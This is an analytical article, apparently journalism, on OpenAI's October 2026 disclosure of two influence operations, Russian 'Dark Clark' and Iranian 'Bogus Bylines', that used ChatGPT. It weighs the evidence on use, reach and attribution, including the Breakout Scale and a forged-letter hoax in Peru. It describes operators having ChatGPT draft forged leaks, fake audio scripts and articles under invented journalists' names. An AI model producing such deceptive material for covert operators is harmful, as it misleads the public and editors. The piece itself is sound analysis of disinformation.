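# What ChatGPT Added to the Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines Influence Operations, According to OpenAI

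## What OpenAI found in October 2026 and how it measures reach

Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines are OpenAI's names for two covert influence operations whose operators used its chatbot, ChatGPT. A covert influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Dark Clark ran from Russia and targeted countries in Latin America. Bogus Bylines ran from Iran and dealt mostly with the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both and published its findings on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

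The Dark Clark operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but also meddled in domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), they ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, with an invented leader, "Mia Clark", and spread fake audio recordings. They mostly asked ChatGPT for help with reports to their own superiors.

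The Bogus Bylines operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors under those names. They placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, most of them small or midsize publications on international affairs, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). ChatGPT improved the articles and helped with the pitches. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few replies or views.

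OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", in a summary quoted by Antoniuk, and that the operators used AI "to make some of the workflows easier". OpenAI does not say in this summary that AI brought either operation a larger audience.

OpenAI's stronger claims are about Dark Clark alone. It called the Social Research Center "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that it had disrupted in two and a half years, referring to how the front was built rather than the size of its audience. Its claim about reach covers only one campaign within Dark Clark, a hoax involving schools in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), one of the operators' internal reports appeared to describe the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had come across so far, because a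 political figure had responded to it in public.

OpenAI claimed that both operations fit a pattern in which campaigns that place stories in established media appear to reach a wider audience than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the comparison is based on 30 covert influence operations exposed over two and a half years. That period covers roughly OpenAI's whole record in this field, since its first report devoted to such operations came out on 30 May 2024.

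The "false front" in the October report's title is an organisation or person that appears independent but is secretly controlled by the operators. Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, described the purpose to NPR as "narrative laundering", which means presenting a message under a think tank's logo or a journalist's name to readers who would discount it if they knew it came from Moscow or Tehran. Fronts differ considerably in how much of them is fake. The Bogus Bylines journalists were invented, but the Social Research Center had real employees in Latin America. They researched Indian communities in the region and relations with India, apparently in good faith and without knowing that they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was their own original work.

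### How an AI company investigates an operation

Researchers outside the AI companies usually start with a suspicious post and try to find out who wrote it. OpenAI can start with the writer's account, because it holds the prompts, outputs and login data. Its investigators then look for the same material in public.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller case in which the procedure is easiest to follow. The investigators had a cluster of accounts whose users wrote their prompts in Russian and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location (OpenAI does not allow access from Russia). The users asked for social media comments, mostly in English, with every linguistic clue to their nationality removed. OpenAI searched for the resulting text and found it on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Much of it promoted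 the website of the "International Burke Institute", a self-described community of experts with a street address in Israel.

The evidence from that point on came from outside ChatGPT. The investigators sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans speak of a traffic-light coalition, so the article was most likely machine-translated from a Slavic language. OpenAI also established that its models had not generated the site's articles, and it reported the AI and non-AI activity under separate headings.

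A text that OpenAI finds did not come from ChatGPT may still have come from another company's model. OpenAI can compare the text with what its own models produced, but it has no such records for other companies' models.

OpenAI also based most of its conclusions about who ran the October operations on account records. In the reports they generated, the Dark Clark operators discussed wage scales, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, and OpenAI inferred that they controlled the center rather than merely observing it. They asked about Politology, a successor to the Russian mercenary force Wagner, "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. That is suggestive, but OpenAI did not name a government body or agency. It said only that the Bogus Bylines activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire.

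Operators writing to a superior have reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found the Dark Clark team taking credit for events it had nothing to do with, and warned, in a line that Bot Mutiny quotes, that claims of impact in the internal reports "cannot be taken at face value". A claim in the account records is evidence of reach only if someone finds the news story, post or official denial it refers to. Investigators can also underestimate reach, because they may be unable to match text that an operator rewrote heavily or posted in a closed group. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI admitted that "we do not always know how content generated by our products is distributed".

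OpenAI ends an investigation by banning accounts and sharing information about the operation. In 2024 it gave other technology companies identifying details of operations, which it calls threat indicators. In October 2026 it gave information on both cases to the relevant authorities. A ban only removes the operators' access to ChatGPT. Posts by one of the invented journalists in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, were still online when NPR published its story.

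### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI measures how far an operation got using a scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution. Nimmo reasoned that people who expose influence operations seldom have reliable information about what the operators were trying to achieve, so they cannot measure success against that aim. He suggested grading operations on what anyone can observe and check from the moment the content is posted. The lower categories depend on how many platforms the content appears on and how many communities it spreads through, and the upper ones on who picks it up.

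The criteria below are Nimmo's, but the examples are invented. They follow one forged letter in which a health ministry appears to announce that it is closing rural clinics.

| Category | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content spreads within one community on one platform | Members of one anti-government Facebook group pass the letter around among themselves |
| 2 | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | The same activists also post it on Telegram; or it stays on Facebook but spreads to groups for nurses and parents |
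| 3 | It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities | Activists, nurses and parents share it on Facebook, Telegram and X |
| 4 | It breaks out of social media and mainstream media amplify it | A national newspaper reports the closures as fact |
| 5 | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it | A presidential candidate attacks the closures in a speech |
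| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | Parliament freezes the ministry's budget; or the letter urges readers to attack officials |

The categories are ranks, so a 4 is not twice a 2. A single event can also be enough to move an operation up. If one candidate repeats the forged letter in a speech, the operation goes to Category 5 no matter how many people were listening. Under Nimmo's wording, a call for violence qualifies for Category 6 by itself, even if hardly anybody reads it. Otherwise, a high category shows that a certain kind of person or institution reacted. In either case, the size of the audience has to be established from other evidence.

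Summaries of the scale differ from Nimmo's original. Johnson explains the October ratings, a 5 for Dark Clark and a 4 for the Iranian articles, partly by the fact-checks and official denials that the stories provoked, but neither is among Nimmo's criteria. In 2024, OpenAI described a 2 as activity on several platforms with "no breakout into authentic communities", which adds a test of whether the audience is real. That test makes sense for networks of fake accounts that reply to one another, but Nimmo's short definitions do not state it explicitly.

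Nimmo now works for OpenAI, which applies his scale. He was director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, when Brookings interviewed him about the scale, and he later led threat intelligence at Meta. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) lists him as principal investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team. This arrangement is less troubling because the criteria are public and an outsider with the relevant links can redo the grading. But OpenAI chooses which links to publish and decides whether a news story came from a particular account.

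According to Brookings, an advantage of the scale is that analysts need not measure any change in the behaviour of the people targeted. A rating therefore contains no information about persuasion. How much that matters depends on what the operators wanted. In their introduction to an interview with Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren, Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and try instead to change what they talk about. Reach is close to being the goal of such an operation, but it may be nearly irrelevant to one aimed at a handful of officials or editors. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that seek virality and fits others badly.

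### Use, reach and contribution

What the operators did with ChatGPT, how far their material travelled, and whether the first caused the second are separate questions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind. Account records are good evidence of use. News stories, posts and public reactions are evidence of reach. AI's contribution is the difference between what an operation achieved with AI and what it would have achieved without it:

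*contribution = reach with AI − reach without AI*

Investigators can observe only the first term on the right. They have no version of Dark Clark without ChatGPT to measure, so they have to estimate the other term by comparison or judgement.

In the Burke Institute case, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write promotional posts, which typically got few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT wrote posts for one of these channels. For the rest, its recorded help consisted largely of logos and of summaries in Russian for the operators to read. OpenAI put the whole operation at the lower end of Category 3. A reader who knew only that rating and that the operators used ChatGPT could easily credit the chatbot with an audience that came mostly from elsewhere.

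The link between ChatGPT's work and reach is weaker in Dark Clark, because an internal report to a superior never reaches the public. Using ChatGPT to write one might free an operator's afternoon for other work, which could matter, but any effect on reach would be indirect and very hard to trace. ChatGPT is more likely to have made a real contribution in Bogus Bylines, where operators used it on the articles that outlets went on to publish. Linvill told NPR that an Iranian operation like this one "would have struggled a lot more" a few years ago. He is well placed to assess how the operation would have done without ChatGPT, but this is still a judgement, since nobody knows how many of those articles the same editors would have accepted in clumsier English.

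Nimmo was more measured in 2024, when KQED reported his comments on OpenAI's first set of cases. He said AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem of distribution, which meant getting the content in front of people in a way that seems credible. Bogus Bylines complicates that distinction somewhat, because an operator who pitches to real outlets uses their distribution, and getting accepted depends partly on good prose. If polished English got the articles past the editors, then ChatGPT did help with distribution, at least in that half of the Iranian operation.

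## What the banned accounts used ChatGPT for

The Dark Clark operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work that no outsider would read, while the Bogus Bylines operators used it to work on texts that they then sent to editors or posted online. These uses partly determine whether ChatGPT could have added to each operation's reach.

### Dark Clark: reports, translations and forgeries

The Dark Clark operators usually wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and most often asked for a report for a superior, whom OpenAI has not identified. Bot Mutiny says that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content, meaning material intended for the public. The order of OpenAI's write-up fits this, since it covers internal reports right after the description of the actor and before the fakes for Dark Clark, but after planted articles and mass commenting for Bogus Bylines.

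To get a work report from ChatGPT, the operators had to tell it what their team had been doing, so their prompts covered activity in which ChatGPT may have played no part. One of the reports described the Peruvian school hoax. That is evidence that the operators knew about the hoax and wanted credit for it, but not that ChatGPT helped carry it out. When an operation comes to light through a chatbot company's records, it is easy to assume that the chatbot was involved in every part of it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts, probably in China, that also had ChatGPT write and polish work reports.

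Lautman (2026) reports in the newsletter post *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators also had ChatGPT translate and edit material. Russian speakers who work on Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru need local news in Russian to follow events, and they need Spanish to be understood there. Only the Spanish text could affect an audience, and some of it may have been messages to staff.

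Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to forge documents meant to look leaked and to write scripts for fake audio, and that some of this material circulated online. These forgeries were the use most obviously aimed at the public, but OpenAI said such fakes were a minority of the workload, according to NPR.

To make a fake leak, someone has to choose an official or institution to embarrass, write a text that sounds like its supposed author, give it a convincing letterhead or voice, and get it to people who will pass it on. ChatGPT's documented help was with the writing. That is a large part of forging a memo, since officials would quickly recognize one in clumsy Spanish as fake, but a smaller part of faking an audio recording, because the script still needs a voice.

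The forgeries may also have mattered more than their share of the workload suggests. In a hypothetical operation where ChatGPT wrote 90 internal reports and 10 forged documents, the forgeries could still cause all of the public reaction. Some of the real operation's false claims did draw official denials, so a disproportionate effect is a serious possibility. OpenAI's finding about the workload is good evidence of how the operators used ChatGPT, but we can infer little from it about which uses had an effect.

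### The staff of the Social Research Center

People did most of the work on the Social Research Center, Dark Clark's most elaborate project. OpenAI found more than 60 articles that the center had published, and Lautman reports that many contained original research. Using the name Mia Clark, the operators hired the researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. In memos that NPR describes, the operators had the researchers interviewing experts and compiling reports.

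The operators paid wages to fill the centre's website, although it would have been much cheaper to copy articles, as OpenAI found that the people behind the International Burke Institute had done, or to have ChatGPT write passable essays on trade between India and Peru. They presumably thought that people gave them something that neither method could. Somebody has to ring an expert to get an interview, and an expert who gives one may mention the centre to colleagues. A suspicious reader who looked into one of the articles might also have found real research by a real person.

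The operators may instead have employed researchers to help justify a budget. They discussed wages in the same reports in which they exaggerated their achievements. Employing researchers is some evidence that ChatGPT could not run a convincing think tank alone, but this possible motive weakens it.

It is also unclear what the articles did for the campaign. The centre's research on Latin America's ties with India had no obvious bearing on Ukraine. The operators may have been building up a reputation to use later. OpenAI suggested something similar about the Burke Institute, which it considered important more for infrastructure the operators could expand over time than for the audience they had reached. Dark Clark's high rating for reach came from the Peruvian hoax and a politician's reaction to it, not from the centre. Neither the main use of ChatGPT nor the researchers' main work was closely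 connected to that hoax.

### Bogus Bylines: articles, pitches and comments

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT much closer to publication. They prompted it mostly in Persian, and Antoniuk lists long articles, pitches to editors and internal reports among the texts they wanted help with. They had ChatGPT refine an article in English and draft an email offering it to an editor under one of the seven invented names. If the editor accepted, they could also use ChatGPT to help write an internal report of the success.

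It is unclear who or what wrote the drafts that the accounts asked ChatGPT to refine. If an Iranian analyst wrote them, ChatGPT copyedited someone else's argument. If another company's chatbot wrote them, AI did nearly all the work and people mainly chose the topics. In both cases, OpenAI would see a user paste in a text and ask for a better version.

A pitch is much shorter than an article, but it has to introduce an unknown writer, sum up an argument and sound like the emails an editor gets from other freelancers. Someone who writes English as a second language can know a great deal about the Middle East and still get the tone wrong. ChatGPT is good at conventional business prose, so it could plausibly have helped with the pitches, though an editor could also judge a writer by other things.

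The operators also needed biographies and social media accounts for personas such as Ervin B. Hoskins. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, his biography called him "an American freelance writer", and he had accounts on X and Instagram. Both platforms publish some information about where an account operates from. X showed that his account connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram listed his account as based in Iran. OpenAI published screenshots of both. Both accounts appeared to be suspended by the time of AFP's report.

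West Asia includes many countries besides Iran, so Instagram's information is the more specific of the two. Location data is not conclusive, because a user can route a connection through another country. But someone posing as an American has good reason to hide a connection to Iran and no obvious reason to fake one. The data also came from platforms unconnected to ChatGPT, which makes it useful support for OpenAI's own evidence of Persian prompts and VPNs. ChatGPT could improve Hoskins's English, but it could not make him appear to be in the United States, and an editor who looked at his profile might have caught him.

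Hoskins did not always need an editor's approval to publish. NPR links to his page in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and post without staff reviewing the post first. The rules there forbid users to pretend to be someone else, but he was able to post anyway. Good English may have made those posts more convincing, but it was not why they were published.

The social media comments are the clearest case of ChatGPT doing the writing itself. The Iranian operators had it generate batches of comments in English and Persian on political and geopolitical subjects. These comments got little response, so the operators had the least success with the texts to which ChatGPT contributed most. Producing comments in quantity was not enough to get much response, though this does not mean that ChatGPT wrote them badly, since comments from unknown accounts are easy to ignore whoever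 writes them.

### Scale, efficiency, fluency and polish

OpenAI says AI gave the two operations scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial polish. These terms overlap, but here scale means more output than the same people could otherwise have produced, and efficiency means the same output for less work. Fluency means natural language that the operators could not have written themselves, and polish means better structure, tone and style in an existing text. All four help an operation produce text, but they don't guarantee that anyone will read it.

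The table applies the four words to each task. Its entries for people are partly inferred, because OpenAI saw the operators' requests but not everything they did before and after.

| Operation and task | What ChatGPT did | What people did | Which words fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark: internal reports | Wrote up the team's activities | Supplied the facts and the exaggerations | Efficiency |
| Dark Clark: translation and editing | Translated and edited material | Supplied the material and used the results | Efficiency, fluency |
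| Dark Clark: forged leaks and audio | Drafted documents and scripts | Chose the targets and circulated the fakes | Fluency |
| Dark Clark: Social Research Center articles | Little, as far as OpenAI could tell | Staff did the research; operators hired, paid and directed them | None |
| Bogus Bylines: long articles | Refined the English text | Supplied the drafts and the argument | Fluency, polish |
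| Bogus Bylines: pitches | Drafted emails to editors | Ran the seven personas; editors accepted or refused | Fluency, polish |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | Generated batches in English and Persian | Chose the subjects and posted the comments | Scale |
| Bogus Bylines: internal reports | Drafted the reports | Did the work that the reports described | Efficiency |

Scale has the least support as an explanation of what ChatGPT added. It fits the Iranian comments, which were numerous and largely ignored, but little else. OpenAI found almost 100 articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. That is about six a month, which one industrious freelancer could write, and less than one a month for each invented journalist. The true number of different articles may be lower, because OpenAI's count includes syndicated copies, or higher, because OpenAI may have missed some. These figures hardly support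 AFP's report in The Straits Times, which presented the case as an example of states using AI to spread propaganda "on a mass scale".

A small team in Iran may not have been able to write six publishable articles a month without help, even if a native speaker could do it easily. If so, ChatGPT's fluency increased the team's output. The articles also became more frequent after the war broke out in 2026, but a war gives writers more to write about and editors more reason to accept it, so the increase would not be surprising even without ChatGPT.

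ChatGPT's contribution to Dark Clark is best described as efficiency, since it quickly writes reports that are tedious to write by hand. It is unknown how much time the operators saved or whether they spent it on the campaign. Bogus Bylines gained the same benefit for its internal reports, but these were a smaller part of what that team wanted from ChatGPT.

Both operations needed ChatGPT's fluency, though to different degrees. The Dark Clark team needed it for forgeries that had to pass as the work of Latin American officials, and the Bogus Bylines team needed it for almost everything it wrote in English. People who prompt a chatbot in Persian can presumably write Persian comments themselves, so for those comments ChatGPT saved effort and added volume.

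Polishing text with ChatGPT mainly helped Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation, because its readers included editors who could publish the text. ChatGPT may well have polished the Russians' internal reports too, but only a superior would have noticed.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University made a similar distinction between the operations in comments to NPR. He thought the Russian "underlings" were using AI as a shortcut, as many people do at work. For the Iranians, he said, AI was valuable "above and beyond just being a shortcut", because it gave them language that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

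Linvill's view of the Russians fits their internal reports well but their forgeries less well, because ChatGPT is more than a shortcut for a forger who cannot write convincing official Spanish. His view of the Iranians goes beyond OpenAI's records, which don't show why editors accepted the pitches. Editors may also have liked the argument, needed copy about the war or been glad of a contributor who asked for little. The pitches that failed would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI's records don't include the editors' replies.

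Linvill also pointed out that the Russians' shortcut helped to get them caught. OpenAI had drawn the same lesson from the Burke Institute, where a few promotional posts led its investigators to a much larger operation. This complicates any estimate of what ChatGPT contributed, because an operator who has a chatbot write a report saves some time but also gives the chatbot's owner a description of the whole campaign. Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write reports, so exposure could well have done it more harm than the saved time was worth. The operation would keep the reach it had already achieved, but the team would have a harder time using the same fronts again.

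### Who ran the operations

OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to Politology, also called La Compania, but it did not attribute the operation to that network. Politology grew out of the organisations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian oligarch behind the Wagner mercenaries. He also backed the Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 American election.

The evidence includes the operators' many questions about Politology and the events they claimed credit for. Lautman gives two examples from Argentina: a fabricated story that President Javier Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires. Earlier reporting had linked both to Politology.

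The claims would tie Dark Clark quite closely to Politology if they were true, but OpenAI found the same operators taking credit for things they had not done. They could have been members of Politology reporting their own work, or a separate team passing off Politology's work as theirs. Their questions about the network are also ambiguous, since people look up their competitors as well as their employers. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both, and the published evidence does not settle it.

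The answer would affect how much can be attributed to ChatGPT. In February 2026 Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, and its partners published an investigation based on leaked internal documents. According to Lautman's summary, the documents showed that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, had taken over Politology and kept it running in Africa and Latin America. The journalists identified more than 60 Russian operatives, who recruited journalists, paid local media to publish stories and worked with politicians. Two Russian companies allegedly helped conceal that the SVR was paying.

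An organisation like that already has money, staff and contacts in the press, so if it ran Dark Clark, it could probably have done much of the same work without a chatbot. ChatGPT may have made more of a difference to a small team without that backing, by letting a few Russian speakers handle documents and correspondence in another language. The Social Research Center had a payroll, so somebody had money to spend. That makes the well-funded organisation slightly more likely, but it doesn't identify the source of the money.

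In July 2026 INPACT, the group behind the project All Eyes on Wagner, found that Politology had been paying for ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Lautman reports that the subscription invoices were tied to Artur Tevosyan, who coordinated activities in the Central African Republic. INPACT did not establish a connection between those accounts and Dark Clark.

An invoice is evidence that someone bought a tool, but not of how they used it. It is also weak evidence that the tool was valuable, because a chatbot subscription costs very little compared with the wages of dozens of operatives. The invoices are better evidence of the range of tools. At least one part of Politology used two companies' models, so neither company could have seen all of that work in its own records.

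Less is known about Bogus Bylines. OpenAI suspected a for-hire firm but could not identify it, NPR reports, and nobody has named a client. AFP treated both operations as the work of states, which goes beyond what OpenAI established. A government is an obvious suspect as the client because the Iranian accounts originated in Iran and argued about a war in which Iran was fighting, but a contractor's location does not identify its client.

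A commercial firm that charges a client for articles or comments would make more profit by using ChatGPT to save work, even if the campaign persuaded nobody. This may help explain the comments, since a firm can list a batch in an internal report as work delivered even if it gets almost no replies and is useless as propaganda. This is a guess about motive, and it depends on OpenAI being right that the firm exists.

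### What the account records leave out

OpenAI's records cover only the ChatGPT accounts it found, so they leave out any accounts it missed, any use of other companies' models, and anything the operators did without a chatbot.

If OpenAI missed some accounts, it would underestimate ChatGPT's role. For example, if one Dark Clark employee used ChatGPT to write the reports and another used it to write the posts, and OpenAI found only the first employee's account, the operation would appear to have used ChatGPT only for paperwork. This is less likely than it would be if OpenAI found each account by chance, because OpenAI looks for accounts that belong together. Still, saying that it "did not see" the creation of campaign content in most cases is a weaker claim than saying the operators did not use ChatGPT for it.

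The operators could realistically have used other companies' models too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and also asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In the same report, OpenAI said it had used Anthropic's published findings to link an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

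If the operators in the October cases also used another model, OpenAI's records would describe ChatGPT's part correctly but understate what AI did for them. An Iranian team that lost access only to ChatGPT could have taken its drafts to a competing chatbot the same day, while one that lost access to every chatbot would have had to find a good English editor. AI as a whole may therefore have contributed a good deal to Bogus Bylines even if ChatGPT was easy to replace.

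OpenAI has the least evidence about work done by people. It knows about the Social Research Center's staff because the operators wrote about them and because the articles are public. It would not normally know about a phone call to a newspaper, a payment to a local editor or a draft written by hand, unless someone mentioned it in a prompt. This gap probably makes operations look more dependent on AI than they are. The centre's articles are a small exception, because its researchers may have used AI without the operators or OpenAI knowing. They believed they had ordinary research jobs, and people in such jobs now often use chatbots.

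OpenAI also has an interest in how readers interpret these findings. It sells ChatGPT, so a finding that the product made "some of the workflows easier" is much more comfortable for it than a finding that the product made propaganda effective. But it also has reasons to emphasise the threat. Its investigators look more useful when they catch something big, and the company has a political argument to make about authoritarian governments misusing AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, says that its mission requires it to build "democratic AI" and to disrupt such misuse. OpenAI had a stake in what it was investigating there, because the Chinese accounts' targets included its own industry. One group generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices, and the report also dealt with false claims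 about ChatGPT.

However, OpenAI disclosed two unflattering facts that it could have left out if it wanted only good publicity. It rated Dark Clark a 5, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted, which told the public that the people behind its worst case so far were among its customers. It also reported that the Iranian operation's articles were still appearing in October 2026, the month of the report and some 15 months after the earliest article it had found.

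But OpenAI's candour is mostly about reach, while the convenient part of its account is about ChatGPT's share of the work. A company anxious to protect its product could safely publish a high rating as long as it also reported that the product had mostly written memos. Outsiders can check much of the evidence on reach by reading the Social Research Center's articles and looking for its former staff, but they cannot inspect the accounts to see whether forgeries really were a minority of the workload.

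The better reason to trust OpenAI on this point is that it reported embarrassing uses of ChatGPT, which a company trying to play down its product's role would have left out first. It said ChatGPT had written fake leaked documents and improved articles that real outlets then published under false names.

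## How far the content travelled outside ChatGPT

Dark Clark's rating for reach is based on a hoax that the operators said they had played on schools in Lima, Peru. Outsiders can check this episode better than any other in the two operations because Peru's education authorities later circulated a copy of the forged letter that started it.

### The Peruvian hoax

The forged letter is dated 12 May 2026 and carries the name of Lima's regional director of education. A copy accompanies UGEL 06's *Oficio Múltiple N.º 00018-2026-MINEDU/VMGI-DRELM-UGEL06/DIR* (2026), a notice to head teachers from one of the city's seven local education offices. The forgers ordered every public school in Lima to hold a 10-to-15-minute activity on 21 May for a national day of cultural and linguistic diversity, and claimed to be coordinating it with the Ukrainian embassy. They told teachers to put up pictures of President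 Volodymyr Zelensky and two dead nationalist leaders, Symon Petliura and Stepan Bandera, and to present all three as heroes of modern Ukraine. Bandera's movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.

The forgers also told each school to send at least seven photographs, a video and a report on its own letterhead to a Gmail address by nine that evening, and promised US$15,000 to each of the three best schools. Any school that obeyed would have been making propaganda for them. An image generator could have produced a classroom with Bandera on the wall, but a reporter who called the school would have learned that the scene was fake.

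The Peruvian authorities confirm that the letter existed and that their director did not issue it, but they do not mention Russia or ChatGPT. The evidence that Russians sent it comes from the account records. Bot Mutiny reports that, in those records, the operators claimed to have used a fake email address in the education authority's name.

The forgery was competent. It cited the right education law and included a file number, which officials traced to an unrelated request for an electronic mailbox. The forgers may have copied the number from a real document or made one up that happened to match a real file. The one odd word in their Spanish is "grant", their term for the prize. A Peruvian official would more naturally have written *subvención* or *premio*. Russian has borrowed the same English word, so the slip fits a Russian author, although Spanish speakers who deal with foreign donors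 sometimes use it too. If anything, it is slight evidence against a chatbot having done the translation, since a chatbot would normally have used a Spanish word.

According to Lautman, the operators told their superiors that some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. Press coverage confirms less than that. La Razón's *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (2026), which appeared on 26 June, reported one such event at the Romeo Luna Victoria school in the San Borja district and described the three portraits. But it quoted no teacher or pupil about the event, only two X users. One credited the embassy with the activity, and the other said they had heard of it from a friend at the school. These users may have belonged to the operation or simply believed the story.

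The file name of La Razón's photograph indicates that somebody sent it by WhatsApp on 25 June, five weeks after the date in the letter. The operators could have sent it as a tip-off, but it could equally have come from a parent or one of the paper's reporters.

La Razón also reported, citing social media posts by the organisers, that the embassy had supplied teaching materials about the Volhynia massacre, in which Ukrainian insurgents killed tens of thousands of Poles. The materials supposedly disputed the insurgents' responsibility. The forged letter does not mention Volhynia. Somebody may have added this detail later, and it was likely to anger readers in Poland.

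The article was otherwise friendly to Ukraine and treated the event as a cultural exchange. Peruvian readers who knew nothing about Bandera would have had little reason to think worse of Ukraine. Another Peruvian outlet, Extra, presented the school event as a controversy in its headline, which was closer to what the operators wanted.

The story then reached Poland. NPR links to a 2 July article in the nationalist magazine Myśl Polska that describes Zelensky as Bandera's successor in its headline. According to NPR, a Polish report on the school event led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Bot Mutiny summarises OpenAI's finding slightly differently, saying that some of the press stories included the politician's reaction. The difference matters because a journalist may have asked the politician for comment,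 in which case the reaction was largely the result of the journalist's request.

Peru's regional director declared the letter false on 17 July, more than eight weeks after the event's planned date and two weeks after the Polish article. He told all seven local offices to have their schools ignore it, and reported that the Ukrainian embassy had denied any part in the activity.

| Step | Who vouches for it | ChatGPT's known part |
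|---|---|---|
| Schools receive a forged order, May 2026 | UGEL 06 confirms the forgery; only the operators' own claim identifies the sender | None |
| Schools hold events about Bandera | The operators claimed several schools; La Razón named one | None |
| Peruvian and Polish outlets run stories, June and July | Anyone can read the articles; OpenAI matched such stories to the operators' claims | None |
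| A Polish member of the European Parliament reacts | OpenAI and NPR | None |
| The operators tell a superior about it | OpenAI, from account records | Wrote the report |

"None" in the last column means that nobody has reported any. The operators used ChatGPT to forge other documents, and it could easily have written a letter like this one. But even if it wrote every word, the letter worked because the operators impersonated an authority that head teachers are used to obeying, offered money, and chose a historical figure whom many Poles detest. Somebody also had to get the story to the press, and there is no sign that ChatGPT helped with that.

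### Ecuador, and what a denial is worth

The operators apparently tried the same trick in Ecuador. According to *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, an article on the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews, forged instructions led some schools there to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater. The regional press treated it as a scandal, and Ecuador's education minister publicly condemned it. The hoax, which had nothing to do with Ukraine, was probably meant to make Noboa look like a president who wanted children to worship him and a foreign mercenary.

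This account is weaker than the one from Peru. BlackSeaNews took it from a second site, which had relied on a third, and somewhere in that chain Politology was described as the confirmed culprit, although OpenAI had not concluded that. BlackSeaNews also says the operators used AI to plan the campaign and write good Spanish for it, but does not connect either use to the letters that the schools received.

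Antoniuk reports that some of Dark Clark's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI counts these as signs of spread, which seems sensible because ministers and fact-checkers have limited time and seldom rebut a story nobody has brought to their attention. Their rebuttals are public and dated, and neither group wants to make the operators look successful. A minister's statement is also much harder to buy than likes from a supplier of fake accounts.

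However, people may deny a false claim that has reached very few others, particularly when the forgers have impersonated them. An education ministry has to disown a fake order even if only five schools have received it, because another school might obey it. Nobody has a similar duty to correct a rumour about a president's shopping, so a denial of such a rumour would be better evidence that it had spread.

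The Burke Institute case is a useful comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, denied being one of the institute's partners. But the council judged the operation's reach to be modest. UNICEF's denial is evidence that the institute lied about its partners, but it reveals little about how many people believed the lie.

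Counting denials as evidence of spread can also mislead, because a government that promptly answers every forgery leaves more of that evidence than one that ignores them, even if its answers kept the audience small. Denials are good evidence that a story got beyond the operators' own accounts, but much weaker evidence of how far it went afterwards.

### Successes that the operators claimed

Besides the story about President Milei's dog collars, the Dark Clark operators claimed credit for two other false stories that BlackSeaNews describes: one that Bolivian banks would restrict cash withdrawals, and one about the sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine. They also asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could pass off as their own work. If ChatGPT found any, that improved the operation's standing with its paymasters but did not bring it more readers.

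A claim like the one about the dog collars is attractive to someone padding a report, because a superior who searched for the story would find it and might not ask who had started it.

To check the operators' claims of success, OpenAI looked for evidence of each one outside ChatGPT and discounted claims backed only by the operators' word. For the Peruvian hoax, it found matching press stories.

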